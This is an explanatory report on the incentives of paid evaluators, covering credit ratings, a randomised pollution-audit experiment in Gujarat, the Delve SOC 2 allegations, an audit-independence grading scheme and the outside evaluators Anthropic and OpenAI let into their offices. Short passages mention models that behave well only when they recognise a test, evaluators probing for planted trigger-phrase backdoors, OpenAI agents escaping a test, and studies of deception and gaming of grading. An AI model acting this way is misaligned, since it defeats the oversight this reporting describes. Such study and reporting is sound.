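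The agency inflates a rating when its fee exceeds the expected cost of being caught. Suppose half of all bonds are bad, an agency's assessment is right 80% of the time, and bad bonds default 10% of the time. A bond the agency judges bad then has an 8% chance of defaulting. If being caught would cost the agency $5 million in future profits, the expected cost of a false rating is $400,000, and the agency will inflate for any higher fee. If bad bonds defaulted only 1% of the time, any fee above $40,000 would be enough. The model therefore predicts more inflation in booms, when fewer bonds fail and more investors take ratings at face value.

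Shopping for evaluators can mislead buyers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose 30% of scribes on the market are bad, and each evaluator uses the earlier test, which 90% of good scribes and 20% of bad ones pass. If two evaluators make independent errors and the vendor publishes only the better result, 99% of good scribes and 36% of bad ones will have a published pass. The chance that a scribe with a published pass is bad rises from 8.7% with one evaluator to 13.5%. If the vendor had to publish both results, a scribe with two passes would have only a 2.1% chance of being bad.

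Competition among honest certifiers gave buyers more information in Lizzeri's model, but Bolton and colleagues find that it can do the opposite when issuers can hide ratings and enough investors trust whatever they see. One honest agency then serves the market better than two, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance to get a favourable rating and overcharge trusting investors. This result does not hold if all investors allow for the hidden ratings.

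Competition can still help if a single agency would inflate its ratings. A second favourable rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so two agencies charge lower fees and gain less by lying, but each also has less future income to lose. In the researchers' two-period version, these effects cancel out, so two agencies lie under the same conditions as one, and the single agency always does better. So more evaluators would not necessarily give AI buyers better reports, especially if developers could commission several reports and publish only one.

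In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies under which issuers pay for a rating before the agency starts its analysis. In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying first removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still choose not to publish a bad one. Requiring agencies to publish every rating an issuer has paid for would solve that. However, an agency paid in advance has less reason to work carefully, so Bolton and colleagues also want oversight of its methods. The same contract terms would suit AI evaluators, provided that developers couldn't avoid bad results by not commissioning a test.

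### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Studies of real ratings mostly fit these predictions. In the strongest comparison, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. According to Duflo and colleagues, the two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that had both judged the same complex debt products. The team that monitored existing products was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

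Bolton and colleagues describe further studies, which found that large issuers of these products received more favourable ratings and that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as competition from Fitch, the third-largest agency, increased. Neither finding proves the cause, because large issuers may differ from small ones in other ways, and other things may have changed while Fitch was growing. But the agencies did rely on a few clients. US regulators found that 12 firms had arranged 80% of the deals in a sample of bonds backed by risky mortgages.

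The case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen is harder to explain with the reputation condition. The firm approved false accounts for the energy company Enron, allegedly in return for other lucrative work. It had many other clients and a lot to lose, so by that condition it should have refused. When the scandal broke, it lost its credibility and collapsed. Perhaps it expected never to be caught, or perhaps the partners in charge of the Enron account cared more about that client than about the firm as a whole. An AI evaluator with a strong reputation could have the same problem if one manager's pay depends on one developer.

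The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts the services other than auditing that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Strausz points out that this could make capture more tempting, because an auditor that earns less from honest work has less to lose. The net effect depends on whether these services were mainly a reward for leniency or income that an honest auditor could expect to keep.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

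The evidence from Gujarat is much stronger, because researchers there changed the auditors' incentives at random. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But many were presumably not taking all the measurements, because doing the work properly cost about 40,000 rupees (some $800) at a typical textile plant, and plants paid an average of only 24,000.

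Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The test covered all 473 plants that needed this type of audit in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and kept the other 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so plants could no longer pick their own. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter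 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of soot and dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same share, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports, compared with the colleges' (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
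| Average gap between auditors' and colleges' readings (standard deviations) | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Auditors in Gujarat's old system seem to have invented readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to be legal without looking suspicious. The colleges found about 44% of all readings over the limit, while the auditors reported about 16%, so the auditors reported at most 35% of the violations. In the new system, they reported at most 86%. Stahl and Strausz's case for seller-paid certification assumes honest certifiers, which the old system mostly lacked.

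The improvement came from changing auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once. A firm's readings in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show a plant within the limit than the same firm's readings in the old system, even though its qualifications and equipment were the same in both.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the overall difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

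The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly at these plants because the regulator was most likely to act on their readings. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

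The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat visits and accuracy bonuses together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The bonuses may have had an effect of their own, because reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when they began, while it stayed flat in the old system. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a college had repeated one of their readings, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

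Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without repeat visits, auditors could keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the visits. A randomly assigned auditor can't do the job if the fee doesn't cover its costs. The package cost about $1,300 per plant and, by the researchers' rough estimate, produced benefits of about $7,300. But it ran for only two years, and over a longer period the colleges making the repeat visits might have started colluding with the auditors too.

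Reputation did some good even in the old system. A companion study by Duflo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 auditors there and found that some were roughly unbiased, while the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. The more accurate auditors seemed to earn more, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties. Clean plants may have hired them because the regulator believed their reports. With so few auditors, the difference in pay could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a developer with good safety practices might pay extra for a strict evaluator, but developers with safety problems to hide would still choose a more lenient one.

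### Which AI findings a second evaluator can check

The Gujarat reform relied on measuring the same thing twice, which is also possible for some AI findings. A second evaluator can rerun an accuracy test on an AI scribe the following week, or check that a safety filter is switched on. Repeating an AI test may even be easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the developer has to keep the old version available and let the second evaluator use it.

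No one can check an estimate of a rare catastrophe's probability by measuring it again. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk at one in 1,000 a year when it is really one in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90%, compared with 99% if the evaluator was right, so ten such years would be very weak evidence that the estimate was right. A second evaluator can check whether the first ran the tests it described and can question its reasoning, but it can't compare the estimate with a known true value. If both use the same methods, they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

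Planted flaws could partly replace repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a funder could give evaluators a model with a disabled filter, or one trained to misbehave when it receives a certain phrase, and count how many notice. This would estimate how often evaluators miss flaws that people know how to plant, but it would be less useful for flaws that nobody has thought of.

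Gujarat's plants also knew in advance when auditors would come, so they could run their pollution controls that day. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test creates a similar problem. Surprise tests would help less here, because the model may recognise those too.

Random assignment would also be harder. The researchers could draw on dozens of audit firms, each of which spent about three days a year at a plant. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, such as financial auditing. That would reduce the repeated work but give social ties more time to form.

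### Grading how independent an audit is

The word "independent" on a report could describe an auditor that a regulator appointed or one that the developer picked because it was lenient. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed replacing the word with three grades, each from 0 to 3, and using the lowest as the audit's overall grade. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, including audits in which another AI agent does some of the checking.

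| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What systems the auditor and the audited agent share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The company that runs the agent or keeps its logs |
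| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most the same cloud provider | Nobody after the record was made, but the provider could have invented it beforehand |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access rights | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Only someone who had broken the secure hardware that produced the record |

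An audit's overall grade is the lowest grade it receives, because one weakness can undermine the whole audit. For example, an audit gets a 0 if a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the same AI model as the company it examines and relies on the agent's own account of what it did.

The middle column covers a form of dependence that involves no money or loyalty. If an auditor uses the same model as the agent it checks, both are likely to miss the same faults, and adding more copies of that model won't help much. The correction for repeated test scenarios also gives the number of independent opinions from a group of AI reviewers, based on the correlation between their mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5,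 even a thousand reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than two.

The paper gives the example of an AI agent that matches a company's invoices with its orders. Suppose the company's internal audit team checks it with a second agent built on the same model, and 90% of the faults that either agent misses have a shared cause. The second agent then catches about 10% of the faults that the first one missed. If the team reports 60% of what it finds, it reports only about 6% of the missed faults. An outside firm with a different model and tamper-resistant records would report 77% of them, if 5% of each agent's misses had a shared cause and the firm reported 90% of what it found.

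Those percentages are assumptions, and the last one looks optimistic. It applies to an auditor that the audited company hires and pays. Gujarat's old system used the same arrangement, and auditors there reported at most 35% of violations. If the outside firm did the same, about 30% of the missed faults would come to light instead of 77%. Yet such an auditor earns a 2 for control, which meets the paper's provisional minimum of 2 on each scale for high-risk uses. A buyer would do better to look at all three grades and treat a 2 for control with suspicion, unless someone else also checks the auditor's work.

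A high grade for evidence can also mislead, because it reflects who could have altered a record but not whether the record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a checking tool that stopped reading some web pages at its size limit, so its records covered only part of each page. A digital signature could still have proved that nobody had tampered with those records. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore state separately what each important record covers and omits.

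The evidence scale would also affect audits by people who have no financial reason to please the developer. METR's October review relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. If the scheme treated a company's account of itself the way it treats an agent's account of itself, the review would score 0 for evidence, and therefore 0 overall, however independent its reviewers were.

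## Certificates in company purchases of AI

At most companies that buy AI, purchasing staff see a questionnaire, one or two certificates and the results of a short trial, and nobody sees a review like METR's. Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds, and the seller built it on another developer's model.

### From questionnaire to payment

The retailer usually starts with a security questionnaire, which asks where the seller stores data, who can read it and how the seller tests its defences. The answers are first-party evidence, and software may have drafted them. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) describes one such case. DeepDelver is an anonymous group of customers of Delve, a company that sells software for getting through security audits. The author writes that Delve's tool answered about 70% of the questions on questionnaires from the author's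 own customers, using policy documents that described safeguards the author's company didn't have. The company sent the answers anyway.

Next, the retailer asks for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's signed opinion, though people often call it a certificate. The report also describes the seller's safeguards and the tests behind the opinion. Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign one, and that it should offer as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. It can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type I report covers the design of the safeguards on one date, and a Type II report covers how they worked over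 several months.

As in Ontario, good data safeguards are only weak evidence about the product, and this agent could still invent a refund policy. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, comes closest to covering the agent's behaviour, but the seller can leave it out. The report covers the seller's systems, but the underlying model belongs to another company.

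The seller may also offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for its AI, assessed the risks and set up a way to deal with problems. RockCyber's *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), a guide for buyers, groups the standard with tools that organisations use to govern themselves, and warns against treating the standard's name as evidence. This is a little harsh, since an outside body does the checking, but a company could fully meet the standard and still sell an agent that gives one customer in 50 the wrong refund.

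AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to what the retailer wants to know. It combines a review of the seller's safeguards with repeated tests designed to make the agent misbehave. The company also has an interest in insuring such agents.

| Document | Who issues it | Who pays | What it covers | Period | What it leaves out about the model |
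|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | The seller | The seller | Whatever the buyer asks | The day of the reply | Anything the seller doesn't know or won't admit |
| SOC 2 Type II report | A licensed CPA | The seller | Safeguards for customers' data | Usually 3 to 12 past months | Wrong or invented answers, harmful actions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The seller | How the company manages its AI | Three years, with yearly checks | How well any particular model performs |
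| AIUC-1 certificate | An approved auditor | The seller | An agent's safeguards and its results in tests | One year, with quarterly tests | The buyer's own data and settings, rare failures |
| Trial results | The buyer | The buyer, in staff time | The product on the buyer's own work | A few weeks | Rare failures, skilled attacks, later updates |

Only the trial covers the retailer's own emails. If staff check 1,000 replies and find no serious mistakes, the rule of three puts the rate of serious mistakes below 0.3%. At 200,000 emails a year, there could still be almost 600 serious mistakes.

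The retailer then signs and often pays in advance, and after that its main leverage over the seller is the threat not to renew. RockCyber suggests that the contract require new evidence whenever the seller retrains its model. If the seller has no good evidence, the guide recommends that the buyer interview the seller's engineers and then sign a document. The document lists the events that would reopen the question and names the employee who accepts the remaining risk, which gives that employee a personal reason to read what the seller sent.

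### The allegations against Delve

Delve began by building a medical AI scribe, then switched to helping other companies pass audits such as SOC 2, which it promised to do in days. It raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its clients to say that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but assured clients that their reports were still valid.

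DeepDelver published its analysis of the leaked files on 19 March 2026. It alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen evidence, and that the audit firms signed them without doing the audit work. It also alleges that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The group is anonymous and hostile to Delve, but it put the files online, so others can check its counts.

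The best-known of those counts, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, is based on DeepDelver's search of the files for particular sentences. One clumsy sentence about "an Endpoint Security Solution" appeared in 493 of them, and another in 492. Those sentences came from the part of the report in which a company describes its own systems. Companies that use the same software to write that part will share some wording, so this count alone is weak evidence that nobody did an audit.

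The stronger evidence is in the part that only the auditor may write. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all of them. Every report stated that the auditor couldn't test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 590,000. Every report also recorded no security incidents and no significant changes in key staff. The conclusion under the cyber insurance heading was about something else in every report, and was always missing the same word.

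Some of the drafts already contained the auditor's favourable opinion, even though they still had blanks where the client was supposed to describe its business. This supports the claim that somebody wrote the conclusions first, but an auditor could have checked them later, since these were drafts. DeepDelver says the final reports matched the drafts apart from an added signature, but it shows the comparison for only a few companies. The finished reports and the auditors' working papers would be much better evidence.

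DeepDelver names four audit firms. It claims that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients went through Accorp, for SOC 2, or Gradient, for the security standard ISO 27001, and that both firms operate from India behind American mailing addresses. An auditor's location is weak evidence about the quality of its work, but it matters if Delve told clients that the firms were American. The evidence against the other two, Accorian and Glocert, is weaker. The case against Accorian rests mainly on a draft with Accorian's name on the cover and Accorp's licence number inside. The case against Glocert rests on a dormant British company and a claim that Delve had started sending clients to Glocert. DeepDelver thinks a fifth firm, Prescient, probably did real audits but received false evidence.

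Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. "We have never signed an audit report," Delve wrote in a statement that Infinity Compliance reproduces. That is compatible with the central allegation that Delve wrote the reports and others signed them.

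By early April the start-up investor Y Combinator had parted ways with Delve. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Delve's founders accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and taking data out of context. They did not accept that Delve had faked anything, but said they were removing substandard audit firms from their network and offering clients free new audits. The chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

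### Lawsuits and the accountants' response

The dispute soon involved people who had never dealt with Delve. In March 2026 an attacker put malicious code into some versions of LiteLLM, widely used open-source software whose maker had obtained its compliance certification through Delve. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, used LiteLLM. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed the breach. Mercor later told its workers in a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that their personal information was affected.

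Workers and job applicants sued. One proposed class action, described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*, accuses Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve of negligently failing to protect the plaintiffs' data. Other suits name only Mercor, including one dated 1 April that ComplianceHub lists. Winning against Delve looks difficult, because the plaintiffs would presumably have to connect a weak audit to the attack. A thorough auditor might have found faults in how LiteLLM's maker released its software, but companies with good audits suffer attacks like this too.

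Published accounts up to June 2026 report no ruling on these claims, no regulator's finding against Delve and no professional sanction against the audit firms. Accounting firms in the United States have to let other accountants review samples of their work. In May the AICPA gave these reviewers general guidance that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If reviewers see warning signs, they should pick several files, often about five, and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients mean that the firm hasn't followed professional standards.

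The profession already knew about the problem. Seven weeks before DeepDelver's post, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted an auditor who said that, at some high-volume firms, any five reports would be the same except for the client's logo. Pawlicki stresses that most SOC 2 reports come from credible firms. She may well be right, but her organisation sets the standards for these reports, and nobody seems to have measured what share come from firms that aren't credible.

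### Why nobody looked closely

A company orders a SOC 2 report mostly to win customers. Suppose it has ten prospective customers, each worth $20,000 in profit, and a thorough audit costs $30,000 more than a superficial one, counting staff time. If one of the ten reads reports carefully and rejects bad ones, a superficial audit saves the company $30,000 and loses it $20,000 in profit, so the superficial audit is more profitable. If two do, the company loses $40,000, and the thorough audit is more profitable. The quality of the report therefore depends on how many customers read it carefully.

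Each customer has little reason to read the report carefully. Suppose a careful reading costs $1,000 in staff time, 5% of reports are bad, and spotting a bad one saves the customer $10,000 in expected losses. The reading is then worth only $500 to that customer, so it just checks that a report exists. One careful reading would be worth $5,000 to all ten customers together. Employees probably have little personal reason to read carefully either, since a manager is more likely to blame them for a missing report than for believing one that an accountant had signed.

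DeepDelver's account is consistent with this. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never opened the report, while others questioned everything. DeepDelver's own company had noticed warning signs, such as how little work the audit took, but wanted to get it over with. When customers began to ask for proof, the company kept quiet about its inaccurate answers because it was trying to close deals. This is one company's story, though DeepDelver had little to gain by disclosing the company's own conduct.

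Even a careful customer could have missed the clearest sign, which was that 259 SOC 2 reports included a sentence about the absence of security incidents. That many reports saying so is absurd, but the sentence looks unremarkable in a single report. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and each customer normally sees only one per supplier, so the pattern became visible only after a leak allowed the reports to be compared.

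The auditors may have depended more on the software company than on the businesses they audited. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about software vendors that send them most of their clients, set their deadlines or sell the audit and the software for a single price. An auditor with 300 small clients may depend little on any one of them but still depend on a vendor that referred 80% of them and could send them elsewhere. The earlier condition for honest reporting would then apply to the vendor's share, so the auditor would have a financial reason to be strict only if the chance of exposure were above 80%.

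### Checks a buyer could have made

Price was the easiest clue, at least for Delve's direct customers. DeepDelver's author was first offered SOC 2 for $15,000 and ended up paying $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts). Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, the experts would have been paid only $30 an hour. The company received an automated scan instead of the test. Buyers who purchase from Delve's customers don't see this price, but they can ask who did the audit and how long it took.

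A buyer can also look up the audit firm. According to guidance from SOC 2 Auditors, a firm needs a state licence and enrolment in peer review to sign a SOC 2 report, while AICPA membership, which sellers often mention, is voluntary. The firm's peer review record may include a letter listing the kinds of work the reviewers sampled. A firm can pass based on its other accounting work, without the reviewers examining any of its SOC 2 work. Many of these records are public. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) matched 261 SOC 2 firms to their peer review records on behalf of Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

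Mondaq lists sensible questions to ask about the report, such as whether it covers the service the buyer will use, when the testing took place and what has changed since. It adds that "zero incidents" at hundreds of companies should make people curious. Some problems are visible in a single document. According to DeepDelver, one client's report claimed to cover all five SOC 2 subjects but contained tests for security only. A reader who compared the introduction with the list of tests would have caught that and the insurance entry with the wrong conclusion in a few minutes.

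The most effective check in DeepDelver's account was to ask for the documents behind the claims. Some customers wanted to see the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company had no penetration test and only a ready-made risk assessment, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly. The same request works for an AI agent. A seller that says it tests for invented refund policies should be able to produce the test cases, dates, model version and failures. Those records could be false, but inventing a detailed set takes more effort than ticking a box, and the buyer can rerun a few cases during its trial.

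### Do certificates change purchases, prices or incidents?

The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from companies that sell compliance services. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such company's advertising campaign in New York, where billboards told AI start-ups that they were losing deals because they lacked SOC 2. DeepDelver's story suggests that a report satisfies some purchasing departments and that failing a closer review loses sales, but it involves only one seller. Most of Ontario's approved scribe vendors got onto the list without any such document.

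Sellers spend heavily on these documents. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* put the annual revenue of Vanta, one of Delve's larger rivals, at about $220 million in 2025. This spending suggests that companies think certificates affect sales, but it doesn't show that buyers learn anything about quality. As in Lizzeri's model, a certificate can be worth buying simply because customers would think worse of a seller without one. Sacra also expects the scandal to push customers toward better-known compliance companies. If that happens, buyers will be relying on the reputation of a company that sells compliance software but isn't the auditor.

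Evidence on how certificates affect prices and later incidents is weaker still. A useful price study would compare the prices of similar AI products with and without certificates. Simply comparing incident rates at certified and uncertified companies would mislead, because companies that hold more sensitive data are more likely both to seek certificates and to attract attackers. They may also be better at noticing breaches.

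If the allegations against Delve hold up, researchers could use the Delve files to compare breaches at its clients with breaches at similar companies that went through thorough audits. If the rates were about the same, the audits probably add little protection. If Delve's clients had more breaches, either the audits work or careless companies chose Delve, and researchers would need more data to tell which. Even a clear result about data security wouldn't show whether an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate makes an AI agent less likely to pay out the wrong refund.

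### Evaluators that work for buyers

If a careful reading costs $1,000 and is worth $500 to each of ten customers, an evaluator could do it once and charge each customer $200. The fees would total $2,000, twice the cost, and each customer would still be $300 better off. This is the argument for evaluators funded by subscriptions or buyers' fees. They can also compare many sellers, which a single buyer seldom can.

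AI suits this arrangement better than data security does. An evaluator can't examine a company's internal safeguards without permission, but it can often pay for a model or an AI product like any other customer and test it. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, ranks models on tasks from fields such as law and finance. For its 2025 study of legal AI products, law firms, the likely buyers, supplied questions from their own kind of work, which makes the scores more relevant to them than those from a general test. But the vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis did, which left readers of the rankings to interpret a missing result.

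A buyer should also find out who funds such an evaluator. Developers want private tests of their models, and they can pay far more than a law firm pays for a subscription. An evaluator that publishes rankings for buyers and sells testing to the companies it ranks has two sets of customers who want different things. The retailer could avoid this conflict by hiring a specialist to test the agent on the retailer's own emails. The specialist would have no reason to please the seller, but the retailer would bear the whole cost, and the next company to consider the same agent would have to commission a new test.

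## Evaluators working inside frontier developers

An evaluator that buys the same access to a model as any other customer can't see how the developer trained the model or what the model does on the developer's network. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI started letting outside evaluators work in their offices and use some of their internal systems. These evaluators can read records that they couldn't get by testing the finished model. But the developer chose them and controls their access, so the value of their reports depends heavily on the terms they agreed to.

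### The promises of September 2026

Both programmes followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing to bring outside evaluators into AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access".

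The companies also made a vaguer promise to the US government. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories of a White House agreement on independent evaluations, which OpenAI calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". On that wording alone, a developer could keep its promise by having a firm test one safety filter for a week. When OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators in November, it tied them to the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger commitment, though he hoped he was wrong.

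Evaluators have tried to set their own terms. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. A developer can reject any of these terms and still find an evaluator willing to work on worse ones, since some access is usually better than none.

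### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a source cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

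The programme has three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publishing rights and nearly as much access as an employee.

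So far only METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

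METR has often worked on weaker terms. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. Anthropic had a similar veto over METR's October review.

A developer's veto over publication matters because readers never learn about the reviews it blocks. Suppose 40 of every 100 reviews would be unfavourable, and developers block half of those. The public then reads 60 favourable reviews and 20 unfavourable ones, so 75% of published reviews are favourable instead of 60%. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many reviews were blocked.

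SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, so Anthropic still has to approve what it publishes. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, having published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. This is a reasonable way to start with a new evaluator, but it means SecureBio is judging the company that will decide whether to expand its role.

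Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is due to test models and try to break their safeguards, and Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task and different terms.

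Apollo has the longest engagement with a published end date. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models subvert human control, which Apollo had earlier argued a developer should be able to make. They can see relevant code and training data, inspect the model's reasoning and rewards from some training runs, and query unfinished versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

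Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, will send staff to work on site at OpenAI for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and gaming of the grading. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results when it decides whether to release a model. That second study could be more useful than the first, because a developer could find problems in its own tests and release the model anyway, just as Supply Ontario approved its AI scribes despite evidence that they made errors.

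METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. A second assessment, whose scope was still under discussion in November, would examine whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour. METR had asked for more. It had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work would be "less expansive" than this proposal. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the footnote is OpenAI's own.)

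Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will use its tools to monitor training runs, find faults and help fix them. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz reasonably thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but because it helps fix them, it is poorly placed to tell the public whether the fixes worked.

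The two six-person teams make the clearest comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Apollo's general policy is to charge its client a market rate |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that raises technical, security or intellectual property problems |
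| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest names |
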